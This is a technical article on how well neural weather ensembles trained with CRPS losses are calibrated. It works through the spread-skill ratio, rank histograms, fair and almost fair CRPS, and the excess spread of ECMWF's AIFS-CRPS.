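# Calibration of weather ensembles from neural models trained with CRPS losses, and the risk of reading one member as the forecast

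## Ensemble forecasts and how their calibration is measured

An ensemble weather forecast is a set of forecasts for the same time and place, called members, that stand for random draws from the ways the weather could turn out. If 15 of 50 members predict rain in a town on Thursday, the ensemble gives rain there a probability of 30%. Weather services have run ensembles since the early 1990s, using models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. In the last few years, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have begun to produce ensembles as well. Several of the leading ones turn random noise into many differing forecasts, and their developers train them with a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole set of forecasts against the one outcome that occurred. A single map from such a network is one draw, however sharp and realistic it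 looks. The forecast is the whole set, and it is useful only so far as its probabilities match how often events occur. Meteorologists call this match calibration, or reliability.

Forecasters use ensembles because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and no model reproduces its behaviour exactly. Both kinds of error tend to grow as a forecast runs on, and a single run doesn't show how large they have become. *On Some Aspects of Ensemble Prediction* (Talagrand, Candille and Descamps, 2009) starts from the observation that forecast uncertainty changes from one day, or at least one week, to the next. The average of the members is also usually more accurate than any one forecast, because averaging cancels details on which the members disagree.

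### How physics-based systems make an ensemble

Every forecast starts from an analysis, the best gridded estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere. To represent uncertainty in that estimate, a weather service makes small changes to it, called initial-condition perturbations, and runs the model from each changed state. Independent random noise at every grid point generally works badly in a physics-based model, so the services look for the patterns of error that grow fastest. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (Scher and Messori, 2020) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) computes singular vectors, the small changes to the starting state that the model amplifies most over a set period. ECMWF combines these with an ensemble of data assimilations, repeating the procedure that merges observations into the analysis to get a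 slightly different starting state each time. The data assimilations alone give members that stay too close together, so ECMWF kept using singular vectors.

Bred vectors, which the American global ensemble formerly used, reach the same goal through repeated model runs. The forecaster adds noise to a past state, runs the model with and without it, and takes the difference between the two results. The forecaster then scales that difference back down, adds it to the next state, and repeats the cycle. Over many cycles, the fastest-growing perturbations come to dominate the difference.

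The other source of error is the model itself. Much of this error comes from the parametrisations, the approximate formulas for processes such as cloud formation that are too small for the model's grid. ECMWF's scheme randomly alters the rates of change these formulas produce, in patterns correlated in space and time, so each member runs with a slightly different model.

The control member starts from the unperturbed analysis and runs the unperturbed model. ECMWF's neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, also has 50 perturbed members and a control, but according to Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, its control starts from the unperturbed state and still receives random noise during the forecast. It is therefore one more random draw, and treating it as the system's central forecast is a mistake.

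### Why squared-error training leaves too little spread

The first neural models to rival physics-based ones were deterministic, giving one forecast per starting state, and most were trained to minimise mean squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, which is smoother than any real weather map. If a storm may pass 200 km north or 200 km south of a city, a forecast of a sharp storm on the wrong track is penalised twice, once where the storm was forecast but did not come and once where it came but was not forecast. A faint smear over both tracks scores better. Possible outcomes differ more at longer lead times (the lead time is how far ahead of its starting time a forecast applies), so the forecast that minimises expected error becomes smoother. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, suspect that smoothing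 also increases when developers optimise a model over several steps of its own rollout, as they often do, with each output becoming the next input. The deterministic models GraphCast and AIFS grow blurrier with lead time. Mahesh and colleagues trained their own networks on a single six-hour step, and these lose some detail at the outset and then hold the rest steady for 15 days.

Blurring also narrows any ensemble built from such a model. Smoothed members differ less from one another, so the spread, the standard deviation of the members around their mean, is too small. Simple random changes to the starting state do not fix this. Mahesh and colleagues needed to combine two methods. They trained 29 networks from scratch, each from different random weights, then added each network's bred vector to the starting state and also subtracted it, which gave 58 members. The 29 networks without perturbations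 had too little spread in the first days, and one network with many perturbations had too little at three to five days. The combination came close to the right spread at longer lead times, but for most variables its spread was still too small early on. In CRPS it trailed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by roughly 12 to 18 hours of lead time on four of five variables. Training on a probabilistic loss aims to make the network learn the spread directly.

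### The outcome as one more member

Comparing spread with error requires a standard for what the spread should be, and the usual one is exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, apply this idea to the members and the outcome together. In a reliable ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member. If someone were given the M members' temperatures for a town and the temperature that occurred, all unlabeled, they could not pick out the real one more often than chance over many cases.

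A testable relation follows with a little algebra. Take M members and the outcome, M + 1 values in all. Under exchangeability they share the same mean and the same variance v over many cases, and every pair has the same covariance c. (The covariance is positive when the forecasts have any skill, because on a warm day the members and the outcome all tend to be warm.) The variance of the members around their own mean, computed with a divisor of M − 1, then has the expected value

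spread² = v − c.

The ensemble mean has variance v/M + (M − 1)c/M, and its covariance with the outcome is c. Its expected squared error is therefore

v + v/M + (M − 1)c/M − 2c = (v − c)(M + 1)/M.

So the squared error of the ensemble mean should equal the squared spread times (M + 1)/M. The extra factor is there because the mean of a finite ensemble has some sampling noise of its own, which adds to the error and not to the spread. Dividing one side by the other gives the spread-skill ratio:

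ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean.

The target spread-error ratio is 1. A lower ratio means the ensemble is under-dispersed, with too little spread for its error, so its forecasts are overconfident. A higher ratio means it is over-dispersed. The correction for ensemble size raises the ratio by 1% for 50 members and by 22% for two, so it matters mostly for small ensembles. The formula uses the error of the ensemble mean. A single member typically lies further from the outcome because it also departs randomly from the mean.

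Published formulas differ in ways that can mislead. In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, a Google DeepMind paper that includes tests on a weather model, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) justify the ratio by saying that the ensemble mean should be as far from the outcome as from a random member. That is nearly right, but the mean is slightly closer to the member because the member is included in it. Their printed formula computes the variance with a divisor of M and keeps the factor √((M + 1)/M). With eight members, the number in their evaluation, a perfect ensemble would score 0.94 by that formula, and the shortfall from 1 could be mistaken for a flaw in the model.

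### Rank histograms and reliability diagrams

The ratio uses only averages of squares, while a rank histogram uses the order of the values. For each case, the forecaster sorts the M members from lowest to highest and notes which of M + 1 slots the outcome falls in, from below all the members to above all of them. Under exchangeability, every ordering of the members and the outcome is equally likely, so the outcome lands in each slot with probability 1/(M + 1), and the histogram should be flat over many cases. Even with a perfect ensemble of 50 members, two of the 51 slots lie outside the ensemble's range, so the real weather falls outside all 50 members in about 4% of cases.

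Departures from flatness have standard readings:

| Shape of the histogram | Where the outcome falls | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | too often at or beyond the extreme members | too little spread |
| Domed | too often among the middle members | too much spread |
| Sloping up to the right | too often among the highest members | forecasts biased low |
| Sloping down to the right | too often among the lowest members | forecasts biased high |

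Ranks exist only for single numbers, so the histogram tests the marginal distribution (the probabilities for one variable at one place) but not the joint distribution (the probabilities for all places and variables together). An ensemble could give the right probabilities for each town and still put rain in combinations of towns that never have it at the same time. One partial solution treats each member, and the outcome, as a point in a space with one dimension per place or variable. It leaves out each point in turn, measures the shortest network of lines joining the rest, and ranks the length found without the outcome among the others. Bröcker and Kantz proved that the resulting histogram should again be flat.

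A reliability diagram shows whether events happen as often as the ensemble forecasts. The forecaster picks an event, such as a temperature above 35 °C, groups the forecasts by the probability the ensemble gave the event, and plots how often it happened in each group. If the ensemble is reliable, the points lie along the diagonal, so an event given a 30% probability happens 30% of the time. The forecasts are overconfident if the event happens less often than forecast at high probabilities and more often at low ones. Small ensembles tend to show this pattern even if their members are exchangeable with the outcome, because a probability estimated from ten members is noisy. Mahesh and colleagues found their ensemble about as reliable as ECMWF's for extreme heat at five and ten days. For extreme wind and cold at ten days, it was overconfident when it gave probabilities above about 70%, though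 it seldom gave any that high.

### Why a ratio of 1 is not enough

Exchangeability implies a ratio of 1, but an ensemble can have a ratio of 1 without exchangeability. Suppose the expected temperature is the same every day, while the true uncertainty is 1 degree on half the days and 3 degrees on the other half. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A large ensemble could be centred on the expected temperature with a spread of √5, about 2.24 degrees, every day. The squared error of its mean, averaged over all days, is also 5, so the pooled ratio is exactly 1. Yet its spread is more than twice what it should be on the days with low uncertainty and a quarter too small on the others.

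The ensemble's event probabilities are also wrong. If the temperatures follow bell curves, this ensemble gives a 9% chance, every day, of a temperature at least 3 degrees above the expected one. The true chance is about 0.1% on calm days and 16% on unsettled days. These average to 8%, so the single point on a reliability diagram for that event would lie close to the diagonal. A pooled rank histogram would show the fault more clearly, with bars that are too tall in the middle and at both ends. Computing the ratio of spread to error separately for each type of day would also reveal it, giving 2.24 for calm days and 0.75 for unsettled ones.

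In the same example, an ideal ensemble would have a spread of 1 on calm days and 3 on unsettled ones. Averaging those standard deviations gives 2, and dividing 2 by the error of 2.24 gives 0.89, which falsely suggests too little spread. The variances must be averaged over places and days before the square root is taken, as Scher and Messori warn.

The day-to-day correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error is a weak test of calibration. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, point out that it need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, because the spread predicts the typical size of the error, not the error on a given day. The correlation should be higher where the spread varies a lot from day to day. When Scher and Messori tuned neural ensembles to maximise this correlation, the error of the ensemble mean and the CRPS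 both got markedly worse.

A flat rank histogram can mislead as well. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, showed that unreliable ensembles can produce one, for instance when cases with a low bias, cases with a high bias and cases with too much spread offset one another in the total. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, give the general reason for the ratio. The expected gap between the squared spread (with its finite-size factor) and the squared error is a sum of three terms:

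−(bias in the mean)² + (bias in variance) − 2 × (bias in covariance).

The variance term compares a member's variance over the whole test period with that of the real weather, and the last term compares the covariance between two members with the covariance between a member and the outcome. All three biases are zero under exchangeability, but nonzero biases can also cancel and give a sum of zero.

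In one of their simulations, the real weather has a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 4, so the members vary twice as far from the seasonal average as they should. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between member and outcome. The squared spread is 4 − 3.3 = 0.7, and the squared error is 1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7. The spread-error ratio is therefore 1 and the rank histogram is flat, but the ensemble strongly over-forecasts extremes. When it forecasts something unusual, the outcome tends to fall among its least unusual members. Dirkson and Buehner found a similar problem in five-day summer forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. In a region of the southeastern United States, spread matched error and the rank histogram was roughly flat after they removed the mean bias, but the ensemble still gave too high a probability to unusually warm temperatures.

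Their most practical warning is that adding spread, the textbook response to an ensemble that seems to have too little, may not be the best fix. If the members' swings are still twice the real size, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between member and outcome, the squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1.0. This gives a spread-to-error ratio of 0.63 and a U-shaped histogram. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to each member brings the ratio to 1 and flattens the histogram, but it does not change the error of the ensemble mean. Halving every member's departure from the seasonal average instead reduces both the squared spread and the squared error to 0.1. The ensemble is then calibrated, with half its original spread and about a third of its original error.

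## What a CRPS loss rewards, worked through for one temperature

A network can learn the right spread from data only if its training loss is lowest when the spread is right. Squared error is lowest when every member equals the average outcome, which leaves no spread. The CRPS is lowest when the spread is right, under conditions that matter in practice. For example, suppose four members forecast 14, 16, 17 and 21 °C for a town at noon, and the temperature turns out to be 18 °C.

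### The score as a sum over thresholds

For every temperature x, the ensemble gives a probability F(x) that the town will be at or below x. With four members, F is a staircase. It is 0 below 14 °C, rises to 0.25 at 14, 0.5 at 16 and 0.75 at 17, and reaches 1 at 21. The outcome y makes a staircase with one step, written 1{x ≥ y}, which is 0 below 18 °C and 1 from there up. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two staircases, added up over all temperatures:

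CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

At any one threshold, the squared gap is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes-or-no event (here, "the town will be at or below x"). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the CRPS as the Brier score integrated over every threshold. The result is in degrees. For the four members it is

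2 × 0.25² + 1 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 1.125 °C,

where the whole numbers are the widths of the steps from 14 to 16, 16 to 17, 17 to 18, and 18 to 21 °C.

If the forecast is a single value, the gap is 1 everywhere between that value and the outcome, so the CRPS is the absolute error.

### The same score as distances between members

Training code works with the members' values, so it needs the score in another form. The distance between two temperatures is the length of the range of thresholds that separate them. Take two independent draws X and X′ from the forecast distribution. A threshold x separates them with probability 2F(1 − F), so the average distance E|X − X′| is the integral of 2F(1 − F). Write H for 1{x ≥ y}. The same threshold separates X from the outcome with probability F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H. Subtracting half of one average distance from the other gives

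E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′| = ∫ [F(1 − H) + (1 − F)H − F(1 − F)] dx = ∫ (F − H)² dx,

because H is always 0 or 1 and so equals its own square. The right-hand side is the CRPS.

For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M, this becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|x_j − y| − (1/(2M²)) ΣΣ|x_j − x_k|,

with the double sum running over all combinations of j and k. The part before the minus sign is the accuracy term, the average distance from members to outcome. The part after it is the spread term, half the average distance between members. Accuracy alone would favour members that all sit on the middle of the possible outcomes. Subtracting the spread term makes it pay to differ, but only at half weight, so members gain nothing by scattering further than the outcome does. In the example, the accuracy term is (4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The six pairs of members lie 22 °C apart in total, the double sum counts each pair twice,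 and the spread term is 44/32 = 1.375. The difference is 1.125 °C, as before.

### The fair version

The double sum has 16 combinations, and four of them compare a member with itself. Those four distances are always zero, so the spread term comes out too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M. The fair CRPS leaves them out of the count:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ|x_j − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) ΣΣ|x_j − x_k|.

For the four members, the spread term rises to 44/24 = 1.833 and the score falls to 0.667 °C.

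The name "fair" comes from Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, which defines the term for members drawn independently. A score is fair if its average over random draws of the members and the outcome is best when both come from the same distribution.

Rearranging the formula shows what the fair CRPS measures. It is the average, over all pairs of members, of

½(|x_j − y| + |x_k − y| − |x_j − x_k|).

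If the outcome lies between the two members, this quantity is zero. If both members lie on the same side of the outcome, it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The three pairs that include the 21 °C member straddle 18 °C and contribute nothing. The other three contribute 2, 1 and 1, so the average over all six pairs is 4/6, or 0.667. The score therefore depends on how often, and by how far, the outcome falls outside a pair of members. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ECMWF's CRPS-trained network, computes the loss as a sum over such pairs because adding terms that are never negative avoids numerical trouble at low precision.

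When forecasters use the CRPS only to evaluate an ensemble, the correction tends to be small. In Ferro's example of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, it lowered ECMWF's CRPS from 51 to 49 mm per month and Météo-France's from 42 to 39, without changing their ranking. For a perfect ensemble of M members, the ordinary CRPS is on average 1 + 1/M times the fair one, so it is 2% higher with 50 members and 50% higher with two.

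The uncorrected CRPS still has a legitimate use. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, distinguish between the distribution from which a system draws its members, which interests its developers, and the probabilities that a user derives from a fixed number of members. For that user, the extra penalty on a small ensemble reflects a real disadvantage, because fewer members give rougher probabilities. But if developers tune a system on the uncorrected score, its members no longer behave like the weather, and Siegert and colleagues warn against reading any one of them as a possible future. Without correction, the CRPS favours too little spread, while the logarithmic score of a bell curve fitted to the members favours too much.

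### The member that the fair score leaves free

Because of the fairness correction, the loss does not penalize one wrong member when all the others equal the outcome exactly. If that member is off by a distance d, the accuracy term is d/M. The member belongs to M − 1 pairs, each counted twice, so the spread term is 2(M − 1)d/(2M(M − 1)), which is also d/M. The two terms cancel, so the ensemble gets a perfect score of zero whether the member is wrong by a tenth of a degree or by 40 degrees, and the loss does not push the network to move it.

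Ferro's analysis of yes-or-no events shows that a fair score must give an ensemble with one wrong member the same score as a perfect ensemble. When an event is possible but rare, a calibrated ensemble will occasionally include one member that forecasts it, and usually the event will not happen. If that member made the score worse, a forecaster could score better by never forecasting the event. The fair CRPS adds up such scores over all thresholds, so it has the same property.

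Lang and colleagues worried about this because developers commonly train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, and they expected the degenerate case to be more likely at such low precision. Their remedy, the almost fair CRPS, blends the two versions:

almost fair CRPS = α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × ordinary CRPS.

This is the fair formula with its spread term multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. They set α to 0.95. With two members, ε is 0.025, and a stray member now adds εd/M, or 0.0125d, to the score. An error of 40 degrees therefore adds half a degree, which is small but enough to give the network a gradient to follow. In the four-member example, the almost fair score is 0.690 °C, between the fair 0.667 and the ordinary 1.125.

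### Expected scores for ensembles of different spread

One outcome cannot show whether an ensemble's spread is right, so the next step is the average score over many. Let the outcome come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, in whatever units suit the town, and let the members come independently from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation s. The difference between a member and the outcome is then normal with variance 1 + s², and the difference between two members has variance 2s². The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected fair CRPS is therefore

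√(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − s/√π.

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2s² = 1 + s², so the minimum is at s = 1, where the members and the outcome have the same distribution.

| Spread s of the members | Expected fair CRPS | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.570 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.566 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.569 | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.592 | 5% |
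| 2 | 0.656 | 16% |

The expected CRPS is lowest when the spread is correct (s = 1), but the curve is very flat there. Near s = 1 the relative excess over the minimum is about (s − 1)²/4, so an ensemble with 20% too little spread scores only about 1% worse than a perfect one. It achieves 97% of the improvement in CRPS from members that all agree (0.798) to members with the correct spread (0.564).

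The probabilities are much further off than the score. With s = 0.8, a large ensemble's central 90% range contains the outcome only 81% of the time. The ensemble gives a 0.6% chance to a temperature more than two standard deviations above the centre, when the true chance is 2.3%. Its spread-skill ratio would be 0.8, which is easy to notice.

Flatness also means that a small gain in accuracy can hide a large fault in spread. For a fixed ratio of spread to error, the expected score is proportional to the ensemble mean's error. Suppose one model is calibrated and a newer one has 5% less error in its ensemble mean, but only 60% of the spread that this error calls for. The newer model's expected CRPS is 0.95 × 0.592 = 0.562, slightly better than the calibrated model's 0.564. A good CRPS therefore does not show that a model is calibrated, and a comparison also needs the spread.

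### The score of a single member

In the same example, the CRPS of a single member is its absolute error. For a random member of the perfect ensemble, the expected absolute error is 2/√π = 1.128, exactly twice the expected score of the whole ensemble. Always forecasting the centre of the distribution gives an expected score of 0.798. A random member therefore scores worse on average than a constant forecast, even though it comes from a perfect ensemble.

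Changing the score would not fix this. Ferro shows that the only fair scores for a one-member ensemble are trivial ones, which cannot tell a good distribution from a bad one. Under any other score, some value has the lowest expected penalty, and a forecaster who always issues that value will beat one who draws at random from the true distribution. In Ferro's example, an event has a one-in-four chance. Always forecasting no is overconfident but has an expected squared error of 1/4, while a single random draw, which is yes a quarter of the time, has 3/8.

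### Why two training members need the correction

Developers train on very small ensembles because each extra member requires another pass through the network. Lang and colleagues used four members for their coarser model and two for their finer one. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) also used two to train FGN, Google DeepMind's model, with the fair CRPS as the loss.

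At this size the ordinary CRPS would teach the wrong spread. Its spread term is too small by (M − 1)/M, which moves the minimum to

s = k/√(2 − k²), with k = (M − 1)/M.

The same formula holds for the almost fair CRPS, with k = 1 − ε. The spread with the lowest expected score is then as follows.

| Members | Ordinary CRPS | Almost fair CRPS, α = 0.95 | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
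| 4 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1 |

Ferro's figures for the ordinary score at two, four and eight members agree with this formula. With two members, the ordinary score is lower, and so better, with no spread at all (0.798) than with the correct spread (0.846). A network trained on it would learn to ignore most of its noise. The almost fair score still rewards slightly too little spread, about 5% too little with two members. By the flatness argument, this shortfall raises the CRPS very little, and it is small compared with the faults a network can acquire in other ways.

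### Bias and changing uncertainty

Real forecasts have a biased centre and an uncertainty that changes from day to day. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, extend the normal example to a forecast with a bias. Let e be the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error, r the spread divided by e, and b the bias divided by e. The expected CRPS is

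(e/√π) × [√(2 + 2r²) exp(−b²/(2 + 2r²)) + √π b erf(b/√(2 + 2r²)) − r],

where erf is the error function, a standard integral of the bell curve. With b = 0 and e = 1 this is the formula behind the first table. They found that it approximates the measured CRPS of medium-range forecasts well for variables above the surface, although real forecast errors are neither exactly normal nor equally large every day.

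A bias increases the spread that gives the lowest CRPS. If the bias is half as large as the random error (b = 0.5), the CRPS is lowest at r = 1.12, and if it is equally large, at r = 1.48. The extra spread partly compensates for the bias. A developer who tunes on the CRPS of raw output will therefore get extra spread, and a user who then removes the bias will have an over-dispersed ensemble. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend that developers also look at the CRPS after bias correction.

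The formula also shows how much each kind of error contributed to a change in score. Leutbecher and Haiden's *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* applies it to an upgrade of ECMWF's physics-based model that worsened the CRPS for tropical temperature at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, by several percent. A change in bias of less than 0.1 K accounted for 86% of the deterioration, a larger random error of the ensemble mean for 14%, and changes in spread for less than 0.1%.

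They also judge the CRPS to be only weakly sensitive to day-to-day changes in spread. In the earlier example, where the uncertainty is three times as large on unsettled days as on calm ones, the ensemble with the same spread every day has an expected CRPS of 1.208, which is 7% higher than the 1.128 for one with the right spread each day. If the true uncertainty were 0.8 degrees on calm days and 1.2 on unsettled ones, a constant spread would raise the expected CRPS by 1%. A network whose spread hardly varies with the weather can therefore still get a respectable score.

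### What "strictly proper" guarantees

Papers on these models usually justify the loss by calling the CRPS strictly proper. The term, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, means that a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution G gets the best expected score by forecasting G, and by no other forecast. For the CRPS the proof takes one line. Averaged over outcomes drawn from G, the step H becomes G(x), and the expected score is

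∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

In the expected CRPS, the forecast F appears only in the integral of (F − G)², which is zero when F equals G and positive otherwise. The remaining term, 0.564 in the normal example, is the uncertainty of the weather itself, which no forecast can remove. Because the difference is squared, the loss is flat near its minimum, and halving a small error in the distribution cuts the loss it adds to a quarter.

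In training, the distribution of outcomes depends on the starting state. For this case, Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that the expected value of a strictly proper score, taken over all pairs of state and outcome, is lowest if and only if the forecast matches the true distribution of outcomes for almost every state. Minimizing such a score therefore recovers the whole distribution for each state, just as minimizing squared error recovers the average. One real outcome per starting state is enough to train the network, provided there are many states.

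The guarantee applies to the minimum of the expected score, which a trained network only approaches. Gneiting and Raftery's argument that the fitted model converges to the truth assumes unlimited data and a model that can reproduce the truth exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that, with finite data, different proper scores lead a model to different solutions. Proper scores also rank imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is. The theorem does not show that, of two imperfect models, the one with the lower CRPS is better calibrated.

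The fair CRPS is fair only if the members are independent draws once the starting state is fixed. If members can influence one another, they can end up on either side of the outcome, and every pair that straddles it adds nothing to the loss. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods…* (Roberts, 2026) examines a simple correction that rescales members around their shared mean to minimise the fair CRPS. With three members from a perfectly reliable ensemble, the optimal correction more than doubled their distances from the mean. The spread became 2.4 times the size that would match the error, and the expected score fell from 0.564 to 0.446, which is lower than the true distribution can achieve. For two members there is no finite optimum.

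Roberts found the same effect in a neural network that corrects ECMWF's forecasts of weekly mean temperature and lets members exchange information. Trained on nine members, it had a slightly lower fair CRPS than a version that treats each member separately, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. Trained on three, its spread was 2.8 times its error. Part of the apparent gain at two to six weeks came from the score, and it disappeared when Roberts applied the nine-member network to 100-member forecasts. The version that treats each member separately gave nearly the same results with three training members as with nine.

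AIFS-CRPS meets the independence condition during training because each member runs separately with its own random noise. Alet and colleagues evaluate FGN by drawing equal numbers of members from four separately trained networks. This breaks independence, so they report the ordinary CRPS for that test. They compare 56-member ensembles, for which the small-ensemble penalty is about 2% if the system is well calibrated.

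The CRPS also scores one quantity at a time. Alet and colleagues average it over all locations, variables and levels, and they point out that a separate model for each location could minimise it everywhere and still produce maps in which neighbouring towns have unrelated values. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, but a loss that adds up scores for separate places does not directly constrain the pattern within a member. Whether members form coherent maps then depends on how the network turns its random numbers into differences between them.

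## AIFS-CRPS: noise at every grid point and too much spread

AIFS-CRPS, the CRPS-trained version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), draws separate random numbers for every point of its internal grid, and the network learns to turn them into weather patterns. In a test over eight months of 2024 it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most scores. But outside the tropics, its spread was larger than its error for a range of variables, probably because the network learns to represent errors in the starting state and ECMWF then adds them a second time by starting the forecasts from perturbed states.

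### From random numbers to weather patterns

The network has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago on a fine grid and condenses it onto a coarser one. The processor, a transformer with 16 layers, passes information between points on the coarser grid. The decoder turns the result into a fine-grid forecast for six hours ahead. Sixty such steps in a row make a 15-day forecast.

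Lang and colleagues add randomness by drawing independent standard normal numbers at every processor grid point, for each member and each six-hour step. A small two-layer network converts the numbers at each point into an embedding, z, a list of learned features.

The embedding acts through layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers. Ordinary layer normalisation takes the list of numbers h that represents a grid point inside the network, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that stay fixed after training. In the conditional version the scale γ and the shift β depend on the noise:

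h′ = γ(z) × (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + β(z).

AIFS-CRPS uses the conditional version throughout the processor, so one draw of noise changes a grid point's features in all 16 layers. These changes have no spatial pattern at first, because each point has its own draw. The transformer's attention creates the pattern by letting each point take in information from others in a band of latitudes. A random change at one point alters its neighbours, which alter theirs in later layers. The network has to learn the right size and shape of the resulting differences from the loss.

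Every member is a separate run of the same network with the same weights. Two members of an ECMWF forecast can therefore differ only because they drew different noise or started from different states.

### Training from a single starting state

Lang and colleagues trained the network on ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2017. For each date, all members start from the same ERA5 state and differ only in their noise. The almost fair CRPS compares them with the single ERA5 state at the time being forecast.

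Lang and colleagues first trained the network to forecast a single six-hour step, for 300,000 weight updates, and then two steps in a row, for 60,000. In a third stage of about 45,000 updates, they gradually lengthened the rollout from 18 to 72 hours. They then fine-tuned the network on ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023, again with rollouts of up to 72 hours. Gradients pass back through the whole rollout, so the network can learn how much early spread it needs to have the right spread three days later. An extra input marks whether a step starts from an analysis or from the network's own output, so the network can treat the first step, where errors in the analysis enter, differently from the rest.

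They trained two versions.

| | Coarser version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the input grid | about 1° (110 km) | about 0.25° (30 km) |
| Points in the input grid | 40,320 | 542,080 |
| Points in the processor grid, each with its own noise | 10,944 | 40,320 |
| Members in training | 4 | 2 |
| Training time | 4 days on 64 GPUs | 7 days on 128 GPUs |
| Time to make one 15-day member | about 1 minute | about 4 minutes |

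In both versions, the loss weights each level of the atmosphere in proportion to its pressure. An error at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, would therefore count a tenth as much as one near the ground, but the coarser version sets a minimum weight of 0.2.

### Better scores and too much spread

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from each version with those from the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model, which runs at a resolution of about 9 km. The forecasts started twice a day from 1 February to 30 September 2024, and each ran for 15 days. Both systems started from the perturbed states that ECMWF makes for the IFS ensemble.

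For most variables above the surface, AIFS-CRPS scored 5 to 20% better than the IFS, with a lower CRPS and a smaller error in the ensemble mean. At 100 hPa and above, it could score worse than the IFS, especially in the finer version, which is consistent with the small weight the loss gives these levels. The finer version beat the IFS on most surface variables. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about the first eight days but worse towards the end, and Lang and colleagues attribute the later result to too little spread.

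Outside the tropics, the spread of AIFS-CRPS was larger than the error of its ensemble mean for a range of variables. The excess was clearest for geopotential at 500 hPa, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up. For this variable, the IFS ensemble matched spread to error better than AIFS-CRPS did. The coarser version of AIFS-CRPS had more spread than the IFS outside the tropics in the first half of the 15-day forecast, and the finer version had more for most of the forecast.

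In the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had notably less spread than the IFS after the first days. The error of its ensemble mean was also markedly smaller, so the lower spread doesn't mean that it had too little. The finer version also had considerably less spread than the IFS for most surface variables.

The loss itself can't explain the excess, because the almost fair CRPS slightly favours too little spread.

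### How starting-state error gets in twice

The way the starting states are made offers a better explanation. Bonte and Vannitsem (2026) explain in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* that ECMWF perturbs the analysis with differences from its data-assimilation ensemble and with singular vectors, whose size it tunes until the IFS ensemble is calibrated. AIFS-CRPS thus received perturbations that ECMWF had sized for a different model with larger errors. Lang and colleagues think this inflation is the likely cause of the excess spread and that their model probably doesn't need it.

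They raise a related problem when they discuss training future versions. Suppose an analysis places a developing storm slightly too far west. The network can't detect this error, so even its best forecast can differ from the later ERA5 state. Over many such cases, the CRPS is lowest when the members' spread covers all of these differences, whatever their source. A network that always starts from one unperturbed state must therefore use its noise to cover starting-state error as well as its own. If ECMWF then perturbs the starting states, the ensemble includes that error twice.

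Suppose, for example, that the outcome varies around the ensemble mean with variance 1 and that the network learns this exactly, so its noise gives the members a variance of 1. If the starting perturbations, after growing for a few days, add an independent variance of 0.25, the members' variance becomes 1.25. The squared error of a large ensemble's mean is still 1, so the spread-skill ratio is √1.25, or about 1.12.

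If the distributions are normal, the ensemble's central 90% range contains the outcome 93% of the time. The ensemble gives a 3.7% chance to a value more than two standard deviations above the centre, when the true chance is 2.3%. The excess spread raises the fair CRPS by only 0.3%, which is far less than the model's 5 to 20% lead over the IFS.

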